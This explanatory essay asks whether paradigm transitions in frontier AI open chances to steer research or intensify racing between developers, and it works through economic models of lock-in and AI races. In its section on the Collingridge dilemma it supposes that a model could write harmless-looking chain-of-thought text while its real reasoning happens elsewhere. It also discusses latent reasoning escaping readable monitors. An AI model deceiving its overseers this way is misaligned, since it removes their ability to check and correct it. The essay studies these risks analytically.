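# Whether paradigm transitions in frontier AI open a chance to steer research or intensify racing

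## What is a paradigm transition in frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A small number of companies, called frontier developers, build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At any given time, most of them improve their models in much the same way. This shared main method is the paradigm, and it changes every few years. A paradigm transition is the period in which a new method joins or replaces the old one, before developers have settled on standard ways of using it.

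Some people concerned with AI safety see a paradigm transition as a chance to redirect research toward safer methods before habits, tools and investments become fixed. Others expect developers to race hardest and share least during these periods, with a few rich firms making the important choices. Judging between these views requires some understanding of how frontier models are made.

### How developers build a frontier model

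Most frontier models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, though many now also handle images and sound. A model's behavior depends on billions of numbers inside it, and training is the process of adjusting them.

Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs a vast amount of text through the model, which predicts each next word or piece of a word (a "token"). When a prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's numbers to make the right token more likely. Researchers track the remaining error with a single number called the loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses text, and a useful forecast of how strong the model will be once pretraining ends.

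The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outcomes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the simple version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. The model works on a problem for thousands of steps or more, a grader scores the solution at the end, and that one score becomes the training signal for every step. This suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

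The steps are mostly text. A reasoning model writes out its working, called its chain of thought, before it answers. In an example from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, a model asked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21 might try 5 and 5, find that the product is 25, then go back and try 3 and 7. An overseer can read this text, but Raschka notes that it isn't guaranteed to describe everything that goes on inside the model.

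Training a model takes compute, meaning an amount of calculation, which developers buy as chips and electricity. Running a finished model also takes compute, and long chains of thought take a lot of it. When the research organisation Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, switching on extended reasoning made it write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

### Scaling, efficiency and a change of method

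Models get better all the time, but most improvements are not paradigm transitions. The clearest way to tell the difference comes from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which separates three things that happen in AI development.

Scaling means spending more on the same method. In Amodei's hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each gain of 20 percentage points requires ten times the training budget.

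Developers also find ways to get the same result for less money, which Amodei calls shifting the curve. An idea that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million and that of the 60% model from $100 million to $50 million. Amodei says every frontier company regularly finds small gains (about 1.2 times), sometimes medium ones (2 times), and occasionally very large ones (10 times). He guessed that together they came to about fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues later estimated about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Amodei says developers put the whole gain into smarter models instead of keeping the savings, because a smarter model is worth so much.

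The last of the three, shifting the paradigm, changes what developers scale. From 2020 to 2023 they scaled pretraining. In 2024 they began to scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, as a second stage on top of a pretrained model. Hardly anyone had spent much on this stage, so raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. That tenfold increase cost an extra $0.9 million, whereas a tenfold increase in pretraining spending from $10 million to $100 million costs an extra $90 million. Amodei called this moment a "crossover point".

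A change counts as a paradigm transition when developers start spending heavily on something different. The size of the gain doesn't determine this. Epoch AI tried to express the benefit of reasoning training as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. It fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores, then used it to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, would have needed to match o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the answer was about nine times as much. Other tests and pairs of models gave broadly similar results, with a central estimate near 10 and a very wide range around it. The estimates are shaky, partly because o1 also spends longer on each answer. A tenfold gain is no larger than the rare, very large efficiency gain Amodei describes. Reasoning training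 was different because it gave developers a second way to improve models by scaling up spending, and nearly all of that scaling was still ahead.

### The transitions so far

A short list would run as follows.

- 2012, deep learning: the success of AlexNet, an image-recognition program, wins researchers over to neural networks with many layers.
- 2017, the transformer: a new network design begins to displace the LSTM, the older standard for handling text.
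- 2020, scaled pretraining: after OpenAI's GPT-3, developers put their money into bigger models and more text.
- 2024, reasoning models: developers begin to scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, starting with o1.
- 2026, latent reasoning: OpenAI's Astra reportedly does part of its reasoning in internal numbers, outside any readable text.

The boundaries are judgments, and other people draw them elsewhere. Sutskever, talking to Patel, described only two periods, an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and said the dates were approximate. The transformer falls in the middle of the first period and doesn't mark a break. It is also hard to place in Amodei's scheme, since a better network design sounds like an efficiency gain. The argument for listing it is that it made large compute budgets worthwhile. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress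 (v2)* reports that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as models get larger, whereas an ordinary twofold efficiency gain saves the same proportion of compute at every budget.

The 2024 transition also involved several related changes within the same few months, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes. Developers used more reinforcement learning, spent more compute on running their models, and had the models write out their reasoning. Attributing an effect to "reasoning models" therefore means attributing it to these changes together.

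The 2026 entry is the most doubtful. The technique, recurrent depth, passes the same material through the same network layers several times before the model produces any text. Researchers had published the basic idea by 2018. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, reported that OpenAI had used it for part of Astra. Raschka thought this highly likely, but noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it and that Astra was still a reasoning model with a chain of thought. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* similarly concluded that the field had not yet left the paradigm in which models need readable text for hard problems. But the technique is spreading. The Chinese developer Zhipu built a looped design into its GLM-5.4 model in November, as 新智元 reported in *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026). It seems fair to call this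 a transition that may be starting.

The end of a transition is also hard to date. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on the reinforcement-learning stage. That November Sutskever repeated hearsay from social media that companies were now using more compute for it than for pretraining. If that was even roughly right, the early phase of low spending ended within about fourteen months of September 2024, when OpenAI released the first version of o1.

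### The two claims

Steering means deliberately changing which methods developers pursue or how they pursue them, but not how fast they go. The first claim is that paradigm transitions open windows, meaning limited periods in which a given effort at steering has more effect than it would before or after.

The best argument that a paradigm transition opens a chance to steer research starts from how few resources it takes to prove a new idea. Sutskever recalled that AlexNet ran on two graphics chips and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. He suggested that even the reasoning behind o1 did not need an especially large amount of compute. At that stage, a small group with a safer alternative can build it, show that it works, and hope that others will consider it. A few years later, the same group would face rivals who have all committed to one method and compete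 on computing power. Sutskever said that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", and everyone began to do the same thing. By then, each developer has engineers, software and perhaps whole data centres suited to the prevailing method, which makes that method more attractive to choose again (path dependence). Someone who wants models to reason in readable text, for example, would have a better chance of persuading developers before they settle on a different approach.

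The second claim is that transitions intensify racing, which means developing faster, or with less care, than one would without rivals. The best argument for this starts from the same facts. If a million dollars buys a huge gain, a rival can take the lead in months, so a developer that stops for an extra month of safety testing risks more than it would in a settled period. Amodei described companies in early 2025 as working very quickly to raise spending on the new stage to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. New ideas are also worth most while few people have them, which gives developers a reason to keep them secret. When Patel asked how one might build models that learn as efficiently as people do, Sutskever declined to share his opinions, saying that not all machine-learning ideas are discussed freely now. As a result, outsiders hear about a new method only after a few firms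 have made the main design choices. On this view, the choices are open during a transition, but only people at those firms can make them, and they have the least time to consider them.

A transition can affect the direction of research without affecting how quickly and carefully developers work, or the reverse, so the claims about steering and racing are not opposites. Suppose, for example, that developers discover how to let a model keep learning after release, and that the model can store what it learns either as notes in plain English or as numbers that nobody can read.

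- Direction changes and speed doesn't. Safety researchers persuade the developers to use plain-English notes, which they would otherwise have passed over. Release schedules and testing stay as they were.
- Speed changes and direction doesn't. Everyone was going to choose the unreadable numbers anyway. When one developer launches early, a rival cuts its safety testing from eight weeks to three in order to catch up.
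- Both change. The rival cuts its testing just as before. But the early developer had let itself be talked into plain-English notes and had published its tools, and copying those tools is the quickest way to catch up. The hurry spreads the safer design.
- Neither changes. The developers adopt the new method on their normal schedule, with their normal tests, in the form they would have picked regardless.

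In the third case, racing helps steering. It can just as easily do harm, because if the early developer had chosen unreadable numbers, the same hurry would have spread those. Kahn's report on Astra covers both possibilities. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, shared that worry, so he urged OpenAI to lead the move to an industry-wide standard.

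### What would count as evidence

The steering claim would be supported by a developer adopting a method it otherwise would not have. That second condition is hard to establish. If the safer method was also cheaper or more capable, developers would probably have adopted it anyway, and whoever campaigned for it deserves little credit. The evidence would be more persuasive if a developer kept using the method even though it was at a disadvantage as a result, or if it had been leaning the other way until somebody intervened. A comparison with rivals the same campaign never reached would also help. Even then, a success shows only that steering can work. To show that a transition created an opportunity to steer, one would need evidence that similar efforts did worse in years without a transition.

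Evidence for the racing claim would be a measurable drop in care, or rise in speed, caused by the transition. Measurements of AI progress appear to show such a rise in speed. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many tests, the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's 2026 study found a speed-up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The exception was a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that showed a speed-up focus heavily on mathematics and programming.

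This is good evidence that progress accelerated around the 2024 transition, at least in those fields, but it is little evidence of racing, because a better method speeds up progress even if developers work the same hours and test for just as long as before. Measuring racing requires data on developers' conduct, such as how many weeks they test before a release, what share of compute they give to safety work, and how often they move a launch forward because a rival has launched. Researchers would need to compare these figures with the same developer's figures from before the transition, and account for other pressures. Funding and competition were growing throughout the period, so a company that cut its testing in 2025 might have done so without any change of method.

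The companies hold most of these figures internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how companies allocate compute. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own numbers and plans to let outside evaluators monitor the key ones. But a snapshot of one company doesn't show how its rivals behaved in 2024. To study past transitions, researchers mostly have to rely on public evidence, such as release dates, published safety reports, and outside testers' accounts of how much time they were given.

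## Why might a transition make research easier to redirect?

The argument that a transition makes research easier to redirect is based on path dependence. A method that developers neglect falls further behind every year, even if it was just as promising at the start, so it is easiest to promote before developers have spent years improving the alternatives.

Economists have modeled this reasoning for other technologies. Their models indicate roughly how much cheaper early action could be, and what would have to be true of AI for those savings to occur.

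### How a small lead becomes permanent

Economists say a technology has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur used a simple model to study the consequences in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), which he later reworked into an influential 1989 article. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks a technology and sticks with it. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also benefits from choosing what others have already chosen.

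Suppose a buyer's natural preference is worth 10 points, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. As long as technologies A and B are within 10 adopters of each other, all buyers follow their own taste, and the lead rises and falls at random. Eventually one technology gets 11 adopters ahead. From then on, even buyers who would have preferred the other one choose the leader, so the lead grows with every new buyer. This is called lock-in, and the winner may be the worse technology because chance decided which one got ahead.

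Before either technology locks in, one extra adopter raises a technology's chance of winning by about 4.5 percentage points, but after lock-in it makes no difference. Subsidies lose their effect more gradually. When A first gets 11 adopters ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 point would bring B's natural supporters back to B, but a hundred buyers later it would take more than 101 points.

Arthur thought the petrol car might have won in this way. Steam, electric and petrol engines competed in the 1890s, and petrol seems to have gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Later engineering studies suggested that a fully developed steam car might have been just as good. Economists have given similar explanations for nuclear and solar power.

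Some assumptions of Arthur's model fit AI badly. It assumes that nobody owns or promotes the competing technologies, but frontier developers own their methods and can pay to change them. Arthur pointed out that a large enough subsidy will displace even an established leading technology, and these companies have very large budgets. Lock-in also weakens if the benefits of adoption level off, and both technologies can then survive.

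### What it costs to switch

Arthur's buyers choose between technologies, but steering is about what researchers choose to work on. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012), a climate economics paper, models that choice directly. Its economy has two ways of making similar products, one clean and one dirty, such as renewable and fossil energy. In each period, every scientist decides which of the two to improve. A successful scientist makes one machine better by a fixed percentage and profits from it for one period.

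Scientists go where they expect to earn more. The expected profit from clean research (c), divided by the expected profit from dirty research (d), is:

Πc / Πd = (ηc / ηd) × (pc / pd)^(1/(1 − α)) × (Lc / Ld) × (Ac / Ad)

- **ηc / ηd** compares a scientist's chances of success in the two lines.
- **pc / pd** compares the prices of the two products. The less advanced line produces less, so its product sells for more, which makes research there more rewarding. The number α measures how much production relies on machines as opposed to labour.
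- **Lc / Ld** compares how many workers each line employs. More workers means a bigger market for a new machine.
- **Ac / Ad** compares the quality of the existing machines. A 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10% improvement to a poor one.

The price term helps the line that is behind, while market size and machine quality help the one in front when the products are substitutes. The balance depends on how readily buyers swap one product for the other, measured by the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of the dirty product raises the ratio of clean to dirty purchases by about 3%. Acemoglu and colleagues reduce the last three terms to one, (Ac / Ad)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)), plus a minor correction for progress during the current period.

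Suppose α is 1/3, ε is 3, clean and dirty research are equally likely to succeed, and the minor correction is ignored. The exponent is then 2/3 × 2, or 4/3. If the dirty line is four times as advanced as the clean one, the price term multiplies the profit from clean research by 4 and the quality term divides it by 4, leaving only the difference in market size. The dirty line employs about 6.3 times as many workers (4^(4/3)), so the profit from clean research would have to rise by a factor of about 6.3 before scientists had any reason to switch. If the dirty line is only 1.25 times as advanced, a factor of about 1.35 is enough.

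These values of α and ε are illustrative and are not based on AI. The table shows how much the answer depends on ε and how long the weaker line would take to catch up if it improved by 50% a year while the other did not improve.

| Lead of the stronger line | Increase in profit needed (ε = 3) | Increase in profit needed (ε = 10) | Time to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1.35 times | 3.8 times | 7 months |
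| 2 times | 2.5 times | 64 times | 1.7 years |
| 4 times | 6.3 times | 4,096 times | 3.4 years |

Once clean technology is ahead, the government can end its subsidies. Scientists keep working on clean technology because its better machines and bigger market make that work more profitable. Under the right conditions, a temporary push therefore has a permanent effect. This is the model's most attractive feature for anyone who hopes to steer AI, since few campaigns can keep up the pressure forever.

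The minor correction makes the task slightly harder. If a year's research improves a line by 50%, the correction adds about 14% to the required profit, because the subsidy has to attract a scientist who expects everyone else to keep improving the dirty line. For the same reason, the clean line has to get about 11% ahead before the subsidy can safely end, which takes another three months.

Delaying the switch means giving up more growth later, because scientists keep improving the dirty line in the meantime. At 50% a year, a lead of 1.25 grows to a lead of 4 in just under three years. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the lost growth by counting how many periods an economy needs, after switching, to reach the output it could have reached in one period by carrying on as before. With the numbers above, and rounding up to whole years, it needs two years for a lead of 1.25 and four years for a lead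 of 4. An AI developer would find the fourfold case very hard to accept, because it would take four years to reach a point that a rival using the old method could reach in one.

### When a temporary push is enough

A temporary subsidy works in the model only if the two products are close substitutes. With α at 1/3, the elasticity of substitution between them (ε) has to be at least 1.5. Below that, dirty production keeps growing even if all research moves to the clean line, so the government has to keep intervening. If the products are complements (ε below 1), so that people want more of one when they have more of the other, research returns to whichever line is less advanced and a temporary subsidy changes nothing in the long run.

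Some options in AI look like close substitutes. A customer who wants a correct answer may not care whether the model worked it out in readable text or in internal numbers. Pretraining and reinforcement learning look more like complements. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, for example, depended on a strong pretrained model. A campaign to move money from pretraining to reinforcement learning would probably have no lasting effect, because better reinforcement learning makes a better pretrained model more valuable.

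The basic model also assumes that progress in one line of research does nothing for the other, which may make delay look worse than it is in AI. Acemoglu and colleagues think this assumption is roughly right for energy, since a better oil rig doesn't improve a solar panel, though they say their main results can hold with some shared progress. AI methods share a great deal of progress, since faster chips and cleaner training data help models reason better both in text and in internal numbers. Shared progress doesn't change the gap between the methods, so a campaign that starts a year late has lost less than the worked example suggests.

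### Evidence that research gets stuck

Some of the best evidence on path dependence in research comes from the car industry. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studied 3,412 patent holders, mostly companies, from 1986 to 2005. It counted "clean" patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles and "dirty" ones for combustion engines. To screen out trivial inventions, it included only those patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States.

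Fuel prices gave the researchers a way to study what makes a company switch from one kind of research to the other. A rise in American fuel tax matters more to a company that sells mainly in America than to one that sells mainly in Japan. The researchers therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each company by averaging national prices, weighted by where the company had patented before 1986 and by the size of each economy. This let them compare companies facing different price changes in the same year.

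A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. The estimates also imply that a company with twice the stock of past dirty patents would file about 47% more new dirty patents, but only about 10% more clean ones. Doubling its stock of past clean patents would raise its new clean patents by about 24% and leave its dirty ones unchanged. Companies also patented more clean technology if their inventors worked in countries where other companies were patenting it.

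Path dependence in this industry was real but fell well short of lock-in. Clean patents rose from about 10% of the number of dirty patents in the 1980s to 60% by 2005, even though the industry was old and still sold mostly petrol and diesel cars. Companies changed direction without a paradigm transition because fuel prices gave them a reason to. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reviews a larger body of work that also finds that innovation responds to energy prices. However, Aghion and colleagues were surprised to detect no effect of public research subsidies on clean patents, which is less encouraging for anyone hoping to steer research with grants. In the theoretical model, subsidies for clean research should work.

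No study of this kind exists for AI, but there are some examples. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes research ideas that win because they suit the available chips and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost out for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the huge numbers of matrix multiplications that deep networks require. In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics chips, designed for video games and films, did this very well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

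Chipmakers have since designed hardware specifically for neural networks, which makes unusual ideas even harder to pursue. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an alternative design for recognising images, which runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the specialised chips in common use. By Hooker's figures, a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so manufacturers design for methods they expect to last. Capsule networks might have disappointed anyway, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

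Software and skills can have the same effect as chips. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) argues that leaving neural networks is extremely hard. People have put years into software such as PyTorch and have developed good intuitions for making these networks work. A researcher who tries something else has worse tools, fewer ideas to borrow and less chance of an impressive result. Funding adds to the problem. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) notes that grant agencies in many sciences want preliminary results, which are much easier to get with an established method.

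Fishman and Hancox-Li also describe a method that looked better than it was because people had spent more time improving it. Transformers had overtaken an older type of network at recognising images, partly because of engineering tricks that had little to do with transformers as such. The older networks became competitive again on large sets of images when researchers added some of these tricks to them. This supports the idea that a method gains an advantage when researchers give it more attention, but it also shows that a neglected method can catch up by borrowing from the leading one, without a new paradigm.

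### What happens after a technical break

Even if established methods are hard to displace, a breakthrough might make it easier. In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman found a repeating cycle in the history of the cement, glass and minicomputer industries. A breakthrough begins an "era of ferment", in which companies try out competing versions of the new technology. Unless patents prevent it, the industry generally settles on a single version, the dominant design. Companies then improve it in small steps until the next breakthrough.

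The original version of a breakthrough never became the dominant design in these industries, and the designs that did win were not the most advanced of their time. This is encouraging for efforts to steer research, because a safer design that performed slightly worse would have no chance if the best-performing version always won. But most of the technical progress that Anderson and Tushman observed came during the eras of ferment, so a company can fall behind fastest when its industry is most open to alternatives.

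The ferment lasted longer, and newcomers had a better chance of setting the standard, when the breakthrough made existing skills obsolete than when companies could build on what they already knew. Reasoning models seem closer to the second case, since developers added reinforcement learning to models they already knew how to build. That would suggest a short window, and developers do seem to have kept their spending on reinforcement learning low for no more than about fourteen months. However, the pattern comes from only three industries, and one of them, cement making, is very different from training language models.

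### What a transition resets and what carries over

Developers keep much of what they have through a transition. When they began to scale reinforcement learning in 2024, they kept their chips, data centres, staff, customers and pretrained models. Changing the design of the network usually requires them to pretrain a new model, but they can still use the same buildings and most of the same people.

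In 2024, developers lacked experience with the new stage. They had to decide which problems to train on, how to grade the answers, how long to let a model think, and whether to reward or punish anything it wrote along the way. Few people had strong habits for making these choices, so someone with a safer way to grade reasoning could offer it to engineers who had not yet built their own.

The argument that a transition opens a window for redirecting research applies only to the parts of AI development that the transition disrupts. Replacing neural networks altogether, perhaps with programs that people could inspect line by line, would have been no easier in 2024 than in 2022, because specialised chips and popular software tools still suited neural networks best.

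Even there, the safer version of a new method may start far behind. Developers usually notice a method because someone has made one version work impressively well, while the safer version may be only a proposal. In the worked example, the cost of switching depends on the size of the gap, not the age of the paradigm. If the first version to succeed is already four times as good as the safer one, advocates of the safer version face the 6.3-fold cost from the start. Fourteen months of improvement at 50% a year would close a gap of about 1.6-fold, far short of fourfold.

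Entrenchment can help safety when the older method is the safer one. Readable reasoning has had two years of heavy investment, while latent reasoning is newer. Path dependence therefore protects the method that many safety researchers prefer, because every improvement to readable reasoning that doesn't help latent reasoning makes switching harder. Researchers who want to keep models readable should hope that the old method stays entrenched and see a promising alternative as a threat.

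A transition may also set back safety work more than the rest of AI development. The same chip can run many kinds of neural network, but a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can't read reasoning that never becomes text. If safety researchers have to start again while developers keep nearly everything else, safety falls further behind. The transition may still be a good time to influence developers, but safety researchers would have more work to do with fewer tools.

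### Acting before the harms are known

Anyone who wants to steer a new method also has to know which direction to steer it. David Collingridge described this difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

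This problem doesn't arise in the climate model, where everyone knows which line is clean. Real cases are less clear, even when the harm is familiar. Aghion and colleagues count electric cars as clean but acknowledge that this depends on how power stations produce the electricity. People have much less evidence for judging whether a new AI method is safe. Plain-English reasoning looks safer than unreadable numbers, but it could give overseers false confidence if a model learned to write harmless-looking text while its real reasoning happened elsewhere.

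Whether it makes sense to act early depends on how accurate the early guesses are. Suppose a campaign to change a design would cost $1 million now or $10 million in three years, and its organisers have a 60% chance of picking the safer design now but would have a 90% chance later. If backing the wrong design does as much harm as backing the right one does good, the campaign's net value is the chance of doing good minus the chance of doing harm, which is 0.2 now and 0.8 later. Waiting makes the campaign four times as valuable but ten times as expensive, so acting now is the better use of money. If the organisers' chance of being right now were only 52%, the net value of acting now would be 0.04. Waiting would then be the better use of money, because it would make the campaign twenty times as valuable for ten times the cost.

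Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem and instead recommended choosing technologies that people could still correct after discovering a mistake. That advice is useful for AI because it doesn't require anyone to predict the harm in detail. A developer that can read its model's reasoning is more likely to notice a problem, and may notice it while changing course is still practical. This is a reason to protect readable reasoning even before anyone knows what latent reasoning would lead to, although safety researchers were still arguing in 2026 about how soon to act.

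## Does a closer contest make developers race harder?

The argument that transitions intensify racing relies on rivals being able to catch up quickly. Intuitively, a closer contest should make everyone hurry.

In economic theory, a closer contest makes developers race harder when all that matters is who wins. When developers also share the risk of a disaster, a closer contest can have the opposite effect. A leader may be more willing to slow down for a rival that is close behind, provided that the rival will then slow down too.

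### Why some laggards give up

Economists have studied similar contests as patent races, in which the first company to complete an invention gets most of the reward. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked when a company that has fallen behind will keep competing.

In their simplest case, two companies get better at research as they gain experience, and both would lose money if both carried on until one succeeded. One company starts slightly earlier, so it will be the first to gain enough experience to make carrying on profitable even against a rival. After that it will never quit, so the other company will have to. The later starter can foresee this and quits straight away. A tiny head start is enough to end the contest, although the follower might have got lucky and made the invention first.

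The outcome can change if the follower can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into two stages, making a preliminary discovery and turning it into something patentable. A company with less experience may still make the discovery first, which can put it ahead. For some combinations of costs and odds, that chance keeps the follower in the race. A delay in learning about a rival's progress has a similar effect, because the follower can catch up before the leader notices. In these versions, companies compete hard when they are nearly level, and the follower drops out if it falls far enough behind.

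In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader in a race between companies works harder than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows.

A paradigm transition resembles the preliminary discovery in the two-stage race, because a company that trails in pretraining may get a new method working first. On this theory, a transition could bring discouraged laggards back into the contest and make the leader work harder. But working harder in a patent race costs money without endangering anyone, and the loser doesn't suffer from the winner's mistakes.

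### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between AI developers who can give up safety to gain speed. A simple example shows why the size of the lead matters in this kind of race.

Suppose two developers know each other's capability, and each chooses a level of care between 0 (certain disaster) and 1 (certain safety). Care slows a developer down, so the winner is whoever has the higher capability after subtracting care. A leader who is 0.2 ahead can take care of 0.2 and still win against a rival that takes none. If the leader took care of 0.3, it would lose to a rival with care of 0.05. If both developers think only about winning, the leader would therefore take care of 0.2, leaving an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 would cut that chance to 40%.

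The outlook improves if the rival would rather see the leader win safely than win dangerously itself. If it values a safe win by the leader half as much as its own, the leader can double its care to 0.4. To overtake, the rival would have to set its own care below 0.2, which would leave it no better off than letting the leader win. But a smaller lead still means less care.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, reach a similar view of races with no finish line, in which companies simply try to stay ahead. They expect a small gap to strengthen the incentive to speed up, and a large lead to weaken the front-runner's incentive to trade safety for speed. This depends on going first being an advantage. Their argument is relevant to transitions because they think sudden jumps in AI capability would make that advantage especially large.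 But they also point out that later entrants can benefit from the first company's research and know more about the market, and that these advantages sometimes outweigh those of going first.

### When slowing down pays

Developers in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety only once, whereas real companies watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore models two companies that can change speed at any time, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed.

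In their model, a company's capability is the total of its past development. Safety is the level of capability that people know how to handle, and it rises at a constant rate that is slower than full-speed development. A disaster can happen only while the more capable company is above that level. It can then strike at any moment, and its hazard rate (the chance per unit of time) stays the same or rises as the company gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

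Until then, each company's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α measures how much a company gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples sets α at 2, β at 1 and the discount rate (r) at 3, with safety rising at half of full speed (g = 0.5). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the hazard rate (h) is 0.9 everywhere above the safety line. Two companies start level with each other and with safety. Their future profits, as a multiple of one period's current profit, are worth:

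Both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + h) = 1 / (3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345

Both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.400

If both companies race, their profits grow twice as fast as if both pace, meaning that they move up at the same speed as safety, but a disaster could end those profits at any time. Pacing avoids that risk and is worth about 16% more in this example. In general, joint pacing is worth more than joint racing if the hazard rate is above (1 − g)(α − β), a threshold of 0.5 here.

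Even so, neither company can bring about joint pacing alone. Suppose one of them is on the safety line with a lead of 0.1, and slows to the speed of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, the leader's profits are worth 0.370, compared with 0.345 if it races instead of slowing down. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to start racing again, and its profits are worth only 0.340. Slowing down therefore makes sense only if the leader expects the rival to pace once they are level.

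For other hazard rates, the table gives the values of racing and of pacing from a level start, and the value of slowing down alone from a lead of 0.1.

| Hazard rate above the safety line | Both race | Both pace | Leader slows, rival keeps racing | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.389 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.340 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.322 | Only pacing |

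At a hazard rate of 0.3, racing is worth more than pacing even if both companies could be trusted to pace. At 1.2, the leader gains from a period of safety work even if its rival never slows down, so the companies can't keep racing forever. Between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, the result depends on what the companies expect of each other. If each expects the other to race, both will race, although both would earn more by pacing. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. Both cutoffs fall when safety advances faster, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

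Under the pacing strategy, when one company is ahead, it may slow down or pause while the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. The danger depends only on the most capable AI, so the follower adds no risk until then, and it earns more by improving. Catching up quickly also shortens the leader's wait, which makes the leader more willing to slow down.

A leader should therefore be more willing to wait for a close rival than for a distant one. With a hazard rate of 0.9, the leader in the example prefers slowing down to racing if its lead is below about 0.29, the amount a company develops in 0.29 periods at full speed. If the lead is larger, waiting costs too much because the leader's profits don't grow while its rival catches up. The 0.29 cutoff follows from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, though they don't report it.

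This is the opposite of what happens in Armstrong's kind of race, where a small lead leaves no room for care. The results differ because a leader that gives up its lead in Fudenberg and Koh's model can share a safe and profitable market with its rival, while in a race with one winner it gets nothing. A transition that closes the gap could therefore help the case for restraint, but only if developers expect to do well when tied or in second place, and expect their rivals to reciprocate.

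Whether companies race also depends on how far capability exceeds safety. In the example, two equally capable companies would both pause if they were no more than about 0.06 above the safety line. Any further above it, they would do better to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period without growth while the danger continued. A transition that made existing safety methods useless could push companies past that point even if their AI was no more capable than before.

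### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

In the analysis so far, each company sees immediately if the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if capabilities stay hidden until a company deploys them. A company could then promise to pace but secretly race. By the time its rival finds out, the company has a lead that the rival can't close, because neither can go faster than full speed.

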